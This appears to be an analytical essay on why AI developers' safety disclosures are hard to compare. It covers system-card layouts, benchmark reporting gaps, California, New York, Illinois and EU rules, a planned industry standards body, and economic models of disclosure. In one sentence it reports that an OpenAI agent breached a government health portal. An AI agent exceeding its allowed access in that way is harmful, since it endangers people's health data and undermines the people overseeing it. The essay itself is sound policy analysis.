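The order of sections in developers' safety disclosures is more similar now than it was in September. That month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) put the tests under OpenAI's safety framework in section 10, starting on page 71. Earlier sections covered jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), health advice, false statements and other topics. About 50 of the first 70 pages covered alignment (whether the model does what people intend) and how well people can monitor the model. By November, OpenAI had moved the framework tests to section 2, where Anthropic also puts them.

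OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic, or both companies may now put first the material that regulators are most likely to ask about. The order has changed in only one document, and GPT-6.2 was an update to existing models, so the next major card may return to the old order.

The companies report biological risk differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides its section on biological and chemical capabilities into tests of whether a model reaches the High level, tests for the Critical level, and additional information. This helps readers see which tests were meant to support which decision. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models were rated High for biological and chemical risks and Critical for cybersecurity, but only Astra was rated High for self-improvement.

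Anthropic has its own biological thresholds, so its result doesn't convert into an OpenAI rating. A reader who wanted to know which company's model would be more useful to a poisoner would have to look through the individual tests for any that matched.

Cybersecurity abilities are no easier to compare. In the September card, Anthropic summarises those of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 by comparing them with its own earlier models. The two models were the strongest it had released, and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost every test. Readers can see from this how quickly Anthropic is progressing, but not how its models compare with OpenAI's.

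The tests themselves overlap somewhat. Anthropic's and OpenAI's September cards both mention ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. Anthropic lists it among its capability tests. OpenAI includes it in the alignment section, where the company checked whether the model would refuse to attack a decoy while working on difficult problems. A high score is worrying in the first case and reassuring in the second, so readers can't compare the two results directly.

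General indexes of ability are a more promising sign. OpenAI's card has an "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index", and Anthropic's has a figure called AECI. Judging by their names, both are adapted from an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each company has its own version for now, but if they published the same index, calculated the same way, they would have something close to a common unit.

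Length is another obstacle. Anthropic's card for an earlier model ran to 319 pages, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Even Mowshowitz, who reads far more of these cards than most people, skips what has changed little since the last one. Mowshowitz writes that much of the material has to be there in case something goes wrong, but looks exactly as one would expect. Each company seems to have developed its own stable text, much like the house styles that Chae and colleagues found on Hugging Face.

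To compare two companies' safety disclosures fairly, a reader first has to work out which documents belong together. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards, addenda to system cards, updates and a model card. GPT-6.1 Terra, for instance, has an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card instead of its own card. Anthropic refers readers of its September card to a separate risk report from August for part of its reasoning.

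### An early attempt to guide model specifications

Developers have also begun to publish model specifications, which describe how they intend their models to behave. These documents are newer and have had less outside scrutiny. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, November 2026) noted that little independent guidance existed for writing one.

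The paper, by fifteen authors, sets out the advantages of having a specification, a taxonomy that developers can draw on, and advice on writing and using one. It also describes eight open problems in specifying safe and desirable behaviour. It is meant for developers around the world, not only American ones.

Like SAE's first recommended practice for marker lamps, the paper offers companies a common starting point before their practices have settled, but its guidance is much looser. SAE specified a colour that a laboratory can check, whereas a taxonomy lists kinds of content for a developer to consider, so two companies could both follow it and still write very different documents. At best it would lead companies to cover the same kinds of content, which safety frameworks largely do already.

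### Test scores without shared settings

Benchmark results should be the easiest part of a disclosure to compare, because they are numbers. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined how comparable the results are by collecting about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

Developers' benchmark scores are hard to compare because the name of a benchmark often doesn't identify the test. For example, GPT-5 was reported to have scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but the original source gives that figure as accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. Another developer could report a score on "MATH" from different problems, and the two numbers would look comparable.

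To prevent this, their system labels each score with a full path, from the benchmark family down to the specific subset and scoring rule. It also flags missing information about the test setup, such as the prompt wording, the limit on answer length, and the setting that controls how random the answers are. Changing any of these can change the score.

At least one of the basic settings was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where both a developer and an outside organisation had reported results, the developers had filled in none of the relevant fields, while the outside organisations had filled in 16.6 percent.

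Documentation of the benchmarks themselves was also sparse. The median benchmark had 10.7 percent of the information that Reuel and colleagues wanted. That figure may overstate the problem, because they built their list of fields from recommendations in 52 papers, and few benchmark designers had set out to satisfy all of them. They also gathered much of the data with software, which may have missed information that a patient reader would find.

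Evaluation Cards lists fifteen other tools and formats for documenting models, data or tests, including model cards, "audit cards", "eval factsheets" and a different proposal called EvalCards. Each is a sensible response to inconsistent reporting, but a developer who wants to follow a standard has to choose among them. Evaluation Cards reuses two of the existing systems and fills in many fields automatically, so developers have less to fill in than they would with another blank form.

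Shared measurement also requires more than one organisation to run the same test, as laboratories can with a headlamp. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one organisation. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. Different test settings may explain many of these disagreements, but so many settings are unreported that readers usually cannot check.

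## Laws and industry bodies that could set a common format

Developers could resolve many of these disagreements by running the same tests and filling in the same form. No American law requires this yet. The new state laws require safety documents and list the topics they must cover, but mostly let developers choose the headings, tests and units. The European Union has gone a little further, with a standard form for technical facts about a model.

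### What each law fixes

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's AI Act places broad duties on developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains in more detail how to meet them.

| Law | What it fixes | Deadline for reporting an incident | Penalties |
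|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A framework on ten topics, a report with each new model, and four fields for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | A published framework | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A published framework, and an independent audit every year from 2028 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Can fall on outside evaluators as well as developers |
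| EU Code of Practice | A framework and a model report with listed contents, and a documentation form that companies may use | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the AI Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of the four names the tests that a developer must run for dangerous capabilities.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the California law, which requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" each of ten topics. These include thresholds, mitigations, security, the decision to deploy a model, incident response, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. The wording is loose enough that a company that uses no outside assessors can apparently comply by saying so.

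California's law requires the report that comes with each new model to include seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and anything else they did to follow their frameworks. The law doesn't prescribe headings or units for these summaries, and developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details.

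SB 53 made reporting mandatory but did much less to standardise it. The legislature seems to have wanted more standardisation. In its findings, it called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because some developers' voluntary documents were inconsistent or insufficient.

Under the law, California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer violates its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. The developer can change its framework without permission, but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

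Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* scores SB 53 against ten principles and rates it no higher than "partial" on any. The low scores are unsurprising because the principles come from a demanding scheme that California never set out to meet. A more useful criticism is that the law can't make independent audits or red-teaming (testers' deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) uniform, because it requires neither.

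Illinois is the first state to require annual audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This requirement may do more for a common format than the law's other provisions. An auditor with several AI clients has good reason to use one checklist for all of them, and developers might then arrange their documents to match it. But if an auditor mainly checks whether each company followed its own framework, the audits will differ as much as the frameworks do.

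The EU Code comes closest to fixing a format. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form with set fields for details such as a model's size, training data and energy use. The form also marks whether each item is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Companies that sign the chapter must record all this information but need not use the form.

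Developers report severe risks in a different document, the Safety and Security Model Report, which they send to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. The Code lists what the report must explain, including why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, but it doesn't provide a form to fill in. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only where publishing one would help to assess or reduce the risks. So even if the AI Office persuaded every developer to arrange these reports in the same way, outside readers might not see much of them.

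### One incident, several reports

Incident reports should be the easiest disclosures to standardise because they are short, but their deadlines and the events that count as incidents already differ widely.

The EU Code calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. Under California's SB 53, stolen weights are a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The law's whistleblower protections define the term differently, and under that definition damage to property is enough. An employee could therefore have legal protection for reporting a theft that the company had no duty to report.

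The EU deadlines depend on the type of harm. CSIS lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. New York's usual limit is 72 hours whatever the harm. A developer could meet every deadline by always reporting within the shortest one, but it would still have to work out which authorities to tell and what information each wanted.

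SB 53 has a provision that could reduce this duplication. The Office of Emergency Services may recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if it is about as strict as California's rules or stricter. A developer that follows the federal version complies with the California one, even if it never sends the state a report. A federal agency could therefore create a common American incident form without Congress first overriding California's rules. Other states would also have to accept the form, which they could do by copying the provision, as they have copied other parts of SB 53.

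### What the CSIS comparison found

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU Code's safety chapter, the promises companies made in Seoul and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine share four obligations, and most also require security measures and protect whistleblowers. CSIS concludes that governments largely agree on how to govern a model but disagree on what to govern.

Only three of the six state bills are law. California's governor vetoed one, and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills are pending. The nine are also not fully independent of one another. The same senator wrote both California bills, and many of the same people worked on rules in more than one place. The researcher Yoshua Bengio supported the vetoed California bill and then led work on risk mitigation for the EU Code, and Rishi Bommasani helped write both the California report and the Code's transparency chapter. The same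 few companies lobbied everywhere. CSIS calls this coevolution, which explains the similarities better than nine groups reaching the same answer separately.

They disagree most about four matters.

The first is size. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and impose their main duties only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU applies its strictest duties from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, and the AI Office can also designate smaller models. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above the higher threshold and about fifteen between the two thresholds. These counts are probably too low, because they include only models whose training computation Epoch had estimated, but they still show that the EU covers several times as many models.

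The American bills and the EU Code also differ in the range of risks they cover. The bills concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most now add loss of control over the model. They generally define a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU Code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A developer that sells in both markets must assess these extra risks for the EU but can leave them out of its California framework.

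Third, the rules differ on who has obligations. California and New York regulate only developers, while Illinois also regulates the outside evaluators who examine their models. CSIS worries that regulating evaluators could discourage independent researchers from examining models.

The fourth disagreement, over whether outside evaluation should be compulsory, has the most unsettled history. New York's legislators included the requirement in an early version of RAISE and then removed it. California's added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but took it out before the final vote, so companies only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept the requirement. The EU Code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. The second exception could matter a lot while few people are qualified to do the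 work.

### Writing existing practice into law

The states mostly required what leading developers were already doing. SB 53's findings describe voluntary publication of frameworks, which the major companies had already begun, as an industry best practice. According to CSIS, bills that stayed close to industry practice became law, while more demanding ones failed or lost their strictest parts. The vetoed California bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills has this provision. An early version of RAISE would have banned the release of high-risk models, but legislators removed the ban.

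After SB 53 passed, RAISE and the Massachusetts bill quickly became more like it. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which the first acceptable version becomes the starting point for the next. The sealed-beam headlamp spread from one state's law to another in a similar way after the industry had agreed on it.

The first federal lamp standard also turned industry practice into law, but it could cite common specifications that SAE had already written. Frontier developers had no equivalent for California to adopt, so SB 53 gives legal force to a different document for each company. This is as if the 1967 lamp rule had required every carmaker to publish and follow its own headlamp specification.

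SB 53 leaves room for an outside standard. The first of its ten topics is how a developer incorporates national standards, international standards and best practices agreed in the industry. If a good standard for safety frameworks appeared, every large developer would have to explain how it used that standard. The law names no document or edition, so it avoids the outdated references that troubled lamp makers, but it gives developers a wide choice. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to align their frameworks with established standards such as NIST AI 600-1, from the US government's standards agency, or the international ISO/IEC 42001. Such advice could make frameworks more alike without changing the law, especially if most companies' lawyers recommend the same two documents.

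### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before public release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, partly because large-scale testing needs much computing power. By September OpenAI had confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

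Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies then decided to go ahead without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

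A Chinese finance site gives one of the fuller accounts of what it would do. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), the body would:

- support safety tests by third parties before a model's release
- write rules for reporting incidents
- set qualifications for the auditors of models and laboratories
- turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards of practice

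The last of these matters most for a common format, because companies that make the same promise would share a definition of how to keep it. The founders were also discussing whether the body should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, currently runs such tests.

The model for the AI body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and which writes and enforces rules for them. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and brokerages that deal with the public generally have to belong. Under the current plan, the AI body would not answer to a federal regulator, and its founders have not said how it would enforce its rules. Developers would not have to belong, so one that disliked a standard could leave or never join. In that respect, the plan is more like SAE's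 early work on headlamps than the meetings with state officials that produced the sealed beam.

Some large developers may stay out of an industry standards body. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez says that AI needs guardrails, and that the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect.

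Gomez has an interest in the outcome, since Cohere's framework contained only four of METR's nine elements and a common standard would probably require the company to change a lot. The objection is still a good one, because if three companies write a standard around tests they already run, they have little to change, while a smaller competitor has to build those tests or pay for them. Customers, insurers and governments could also demand certification, which would make a voluntary standard hard to refuse. Chrysler had a similar but milder complaint about General Motors' rectangular headlamp.

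Opening membership to smaller developers and giving members votes that don't depend on their size would reduce the danger but not remove it. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that such design choices would decide whether a FINRA-style body worked.

There was no sign by early December 2026 that the authority had launched.

The White House has reached its own agreement with six companies, including Meta. In September they signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which calls for internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and that nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

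*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. Each will form a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and will have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Because the standards are internal, six companies could meet the January deadline with six different sets. The agreement may have attracted Meta partly because it let each company write its own standards.

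### Federal pre-emption

Congress could make the American rules uniform faster than the companies can, but it has not yet agreed on a federal rule to replace the state ones.

In 2025 Congress considered banning state AI legislation for ten years but dropped the idea. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's SB 53 took effect the following month.

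Later proposals combined pre-emption with federal duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. According to CSIS, its section on frontier AI had much the same core as the state bills, so it would have replaced state laws on AI development with similar federal rules. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models.

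By December the politics had changed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three federal proposals, none of which would displace stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who would do the testing and against what standard:

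- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet safety standards that the government sets.
- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, and would rely on independent verification organisations.
- The FRONTIER Act would also rely on such organisations, but without binding federal safety standards.

SAFE would come closest to shared measurement, because one agency would set the standards and test every company's models. MONITOR's licences would probably lead to a common application form, but the verification organisations might still run different tests. FRONTIER would leave the most to be decided later.

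None of the three bills is close to producing a disclosure form. SAFE is the only one with sponsors from both parties, and most of its provisions would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. Duball reported at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

The three bills would also standardise less than the 1966 vehicle safety law did for lamps. A federal AI law that leaves stronger state laws in place would set only a minimum, so California or Illinois could still require more. This is probably better for safety than a weak national rule that states couldn't strengthen, but developers would have to add state-specific material to their federal report.

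### International declarations

Recent international declarations are too general to fix a format, and none has the force of law.

The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call in November 2026. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

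Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. If the members agreed, the size of their economies would make the compact more significant. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. A compact acceptable to both would probably have loose disclosure requirements, at least at first.

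Companies have also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among the signatories. A company can endorse a principle without changing its system card.

National laws could do more. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification, safety evidence before release and mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in current regulation. Australia is planning tougher rules after an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Either country could prescribe a disclosure form for developers that operate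 there. But most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and they might respond to unusual requirements in a smaller market by adding a separate annex rather than changing the main document.

The UN lighting regulations are based on a 1958 agreement, and no comparable agreement exists for AI disclosures. Governments that apply one of the regulations have accepted a common technical text and a way of approving products against it.

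### One form or several

The US could plausibly have a single form soon. The state laws have grown more alike, only a few companies have to comply with them, and those companies are already discussing common standards. There are now federal bills that could turn such standards into law. If the Standards Authority wrote a good template and California accepted it as an industry best practice, it might spread before Congress passed anything.

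But this depends on several events that have not happened. The authority has not launched, Meta's chief executive opposes it, and the federal bills differ on who should test models. The state laws are also similar mainly in the topics they cover. RAISE moved closer to SB 53 but did not gain a detailed format, because SB 53 didn't have one.

The case for separate American, European and Chinese forms is stronger. EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, and the main risk report they require goes to a regulator rather than the public. Under the AI Act, European technical standards are expected to replace the Code eventually, and regulators would presume that a developer following those standards complied with the Act. The standards could set the form's fields and perhaps its tests. If they came before an American form, American companies might use them in the US too to save work, but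 American legislators have shown little interest in the EU's wider list of risks.

China already has a more exact system, though for a different problem. Generative AI services for the public generally have to register with the authorities, and a 2024 document from a national standards committee, TC260-003, sets numerical pass marks for their answers, such as requiring at least 90 percent of a sample to be acceptable. The tests mostly concern unlawful or politically unacceptable content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so their results would be of little use for assessing the catastrophic risks in a Californian framework. Having shared national tests does not necessarily bring a country closer to a common international format.

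The differences between governments will probably last for some time, as they did with headlamps, because each has its own regulator and its own idea of what a disclosure is for. Incident reports are the best candidate for an early common format because they need only a few fields, the American laws already define similar events, and SB 53 lets California accept a federal version. System cards will be harder to align because companies could use the same headings and still choose their own tests.

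## Who gains from a common format

Laws and industry bodies would matter less if developers gained enough from a common format to adopt one voluntarily. Carmakers did roughly this with the sealed-beam headlamp, which was on new American cars nearly thirty years before the first federal lamp standard. A small model from the economics of compatible products helps explain why carmakers converged and why AI developers may not.

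### Two firms with two formats

Suppose two firms use different formats, and one considers switching to the other's. The switch would cost that firm *s*. Once they share a format, each firm gains *g*, and the people who rely on it (its readers) gain *r* in total.

The firm that switches gains g − s, so it will switch unprompted only if g is greater than s. But the other firm also gains g and readers gain r, so the switch is worthwhile overall whenever 2g + r is greater than s. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the model.

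| | Lamps | AI disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to each firm from sharing (g) | 4 | 1 |
| Cost of switching (s) | 3 | 3 |
| Gain to readers (r) | 0 or more | 10 |
| Result for the firm that switches (g − s) | +1 | −2 |
| Result for the other firm (g) | +4 | +1 |
| Result for everyone (2g + r − s) | +5 or more | +9 |

The carmaker switches because it gains by doing so. The AI developer would lose 2 by switching, so it doesn't, although its switch would be worth 9 to everyone together. The other developer would gain only 1, so it couldn't pay the first enough to switch. If members of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI considered only their own gains, they would therefore have no reason to agree on a common format.

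The figure of 10 for readers is a guess, but any figure above 1 would make the switch worthwhile overall. Below 1, a law forcing the switch would do more harm than good. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of disclosure, describes a similar theoretical result, that compulsory disclosure is excessive for society as a whole if cost is the only reason firms stay silent.

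### Waiting for the other firm

Even in the lamp case, each carmaker has a reason to wait, because it gets 1 if it switches but 4 if its rival does. *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell, 1996) models standard-setting as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Farrell finds that the process can be far too slow, although formal agreement has important advantages over leaving the standard to the market. Engineers were working on American headlamps by about 1915, and the decisive vote came in 1939.

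*Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways to reach a common standard. Firms can negotiate before anyone commits, or one firm can commit and the others can follow. The vote on the sealed beam was an example of the first. The turquoise lamps on Chinese cars spread the second way, after one carmaker started the trend.

The firms might also adopt a new, neutral format instead of one firm's existing format, in which case both pay s. Each carmaker still gains 1 if both adopt it, but a carmaker that adopts it alone loses 3. The meetings on headlamps probably helped because a company could see that its rivals and the state officials were going to accept the same lamp.

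Such a meeting wouldn't be enough for the AI developers, because each would lose 2 even if it were certain the other would follow. The neutral format would still be worth 6 to everyone combined (2 + 10 − 6), so the problem is who pays for it.

### Why carmakers gain more than developers

The historical record supports the high g for lamps. When every state accepted the same lamp, a company could sell the same car across the country, and easy replacements made that car more attractive to buyers.

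A common format benefits the carmaker's own customers as well as the people who read their signals, because a driver whose brake light confuses the driver behind risks being hit.

Switching cost carmakers money, as Chrysler's complaint about rectangular headlamps shows, but they could spend less by waiting for a planned redesign.

Rear turn signals are a useful check on the model. An American carmaker gains almost nothing by switching from red to amber, so g is close to zero. Many carmakers have not switched, as the model predicts.

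Many readers of AI disclosures are regulators, researchers and journalists rather than customers. They would save a great deal of work if they could compare companies directly, but they don't pay the developer for this. Reuel and colleagues similarly argue that fragmented reporting of test results burdens the people who use those results for decisions about deployment, regulation or science, not those who develop the evaluations.

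Switching to a common format takes staff time. Reuel and colleagues write that new forms and checklists duplicate work that teams have already done for their system cards, and that evaluators have not used such forms much in the past. Filling in a fixed field might also reveal something that a developer considers a trade secret. CSIS notes that the industry prefers flexible rules because companies differ in their products and business models.

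Competition will also make a company reluctant to hold back its model while staff rearrange the test results when rivals' system cards come out eight days apart, as they did in November 2026.

Developers would still gain from a common format. They have to satisfy California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, and one report that all of them accepted would save work. They also want the public to trust them. Anthropic proposed its own disclosure framework to legislators. CSIS says the company designed it for state, federal or international use and only for the largest developers. The proposal is evidence that g is above zero for at least one company, though a developer that writes the proposal can also keep its own s low.

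### When a common format makes one firm look worse

A common format could also reveal that one company's safeguards are worse than its rivals'. Let *e* be the company's loss from that disclosure, for example because customers leave or officials start asking questions. The company then gets g − e − s from switching. If e is 2, its result falls from −2 to −4.

The sealed beam carried little risk of this kind, because identical units couldn't make one company's headlamps look worse than another's. A common disclosure format is useful because it shows such differences between developers. *Choosing How to Compete* (Besen and Farrell, 1994) distinguishes competition to establish a standard from competition within one, and notes that firms may disagree about which they prefer. A developer with strong test results might welcome competition within a shared format, while one with weak results would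 probably rather keep its own format.

Existing rankings give some indication of who would lose from a common format. CSIS cites a tracker of the promises made at the Seoul summit that gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse. But such rankings are already public, so a common format might add less exposure than companies fear.

Part of e is also someone else's gain. If a bank leaves the weaker developer for a safer one, the safer developer gets the business, and the switch may still be worth 9 overall. One purpose of disclosure is to move customers to safer products.

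The better company may not welcome the comparison either. Hotz and Xiao (2006) show that, with certain mixes of customer preferences, more information about quality makes buyers more willing to switch suppliers, which intensifies price competition and lowers profits. Firms with good or bad products may then prefer not to disclose, even if disclosure is free.

Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own cigarettes were less harmful than others. Similarly, even the AI developer with the safest model on the market might not want to publish a clear table of how much such models help people build weapons.

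### Adding a fine

A legal requirement can change the result. Let *f* be the fine for ignoring a compulsory format and *q* the chance that the regulator detects the violation. A firm that refuses to comply expects to pay qf, so it complies if:

g − e + qf > s

For the weaker developer, with g = 1, e = 2 and s = 3, the expected fine must be greater than 4. A fine of 5 works only if the chance of detection is above 80 percent, while a fine of 20 works if the chance is above 20 percent.

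A carmaker that sold a non-compliant headlamp could lose a state's market or, after 1967, the national one. AI developers face much smaller penalties so far. California's maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the law's main duties, though the EU's maximum is much larger. California's law also doesn't prescribe headings for safety frameworks, so it imposes no fine on developers for using different ones.

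The chance of detection, q, depends on what the law requires. Anybody can see whether a system card has the required headings, so q would be close to 1 for violations of the format. It would be much lower for false results, because a regulator would have to repeat the tests or rely on somebody who had. A law could therefore standardise the format of system cards fairly easily without making the results accurate.

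### Why silence can count as bad news

Two papers from 1981 give reasons to expect that companies will disclose poor results even without a legal requirement, contrary to what the argument so far suggests. Suppose three developers have safety scores of 9, 6 and 3. Each knows its own score, and readers know the three scores but not which developer has which. Each developer benefits if readers think its score is high. It can disclose its score at no cost, and readers can check it.

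| Who has disclosed | What readers expect of a silent developer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6, the average of 9, 6 and 3 | The developer with 9 discloses |
| The developer with 9 | 4.5, the average of 6 and 3 | The developer with 6 discloses |
| The developers with 9 and 6 | 3 | The last developer gains nothing from silence |

In a process economists call unravelling, the best developer discloses first to distinguish itself. This lowers readers' opinion of the rest, so the next best discloses too, and so on. Eventually, readers can infer a developer's score even if it discloses nothing.

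*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows that the argument works even without competitors. Grossman imagines a single seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If the seller promises at least six, buyers should assume exactly six, so the seller can't do better than tell the whole truth.

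On this view, a government wouldn't need to force AI developers to disclose their test results. Sceptical readers would do the job.

### What happens when readers can't check

The result depends on claims that outsiders can easily verify. Grossman's examples include the weight of a diamond and the number of oranges in a box. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to verify, and so is an AI developer's claim that its safeguards are robust.

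If readers can't check the scores, the developers with 3 and 6 can also claim 9, gaining 6 and 3 points respectively as long as readers believe them. Soon all three claim 9, and sensible readers go back to expecting the average of 6 from each. The safest developer then gets no credit for its honest 9 and has little reason to spend money on better disclosure.

A penalty for false statements could restore honesty, but only if the expected penalty exceeds the 6 points the worst developer gains by lying. If q is low, f has to be very high.

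Truthful statements can mislead too. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who can conceal information but can't misreport it. The salesman will disclose everything only if the buyer can tell when he has kept something back. A reader of a system card usually can't tell this, because the developer may have run tests that it never mentioned.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the facts, in which case the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer has run five tests, with scores of 9, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and a reader has time for only two. The developer reports the 9 and the 8. The reader can infer that the other three scores are no higher than 8, but not that one of them is 2.

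The best argument for a common format is probably that a standard summary would stop developers from choosing which results to put first. This matters most when system cards run to hundreds of pages. The summary would also show omissions as empty fields, which readers could treat as bad news.

Readers may not treat missing information as a bad sign. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used laboratory experiments to test whether people do this. One participant held information and another had to act on it. Participants with information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the participants who had to act were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback.

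Readers of AI documentation get little feedback of this kind, since a model whose documentation omits a worrying test result may never cause a disaster. Professional evaluators are probably more suspicious than the average participant in an experiment, but many people who rely on these documents are not evaluators.

A duty to publish all findings can also lead sellers to gather less information, according to theoretical work that Dranove and Jin describe. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects. A law that required AI developers to publish every test for dangerous capabilities could discourage testing, unless it also required a minimum set of tests.

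### Customers, insurers and investors

The case for voluntary convergence is stronger if g grows over time. A business customer that uses models from several developers has to compare their safety documents, and a large customer could make a common form a condition of its contracts. Because such a customer pays the developer, its gain from comparable documents becomes part of g.

In 1894 an American association of fire insurers set up a bureau, later Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical devices for a fee. According to Dranove and Jin, its reports let makers of safer devices stand out from inferior competitors. Many health insurers refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals that lack the industry's accreditation. An insurer that covered AI developers or their customers could likewise insist on a standard report, and would want it to be accurate because it would pay for the losses.

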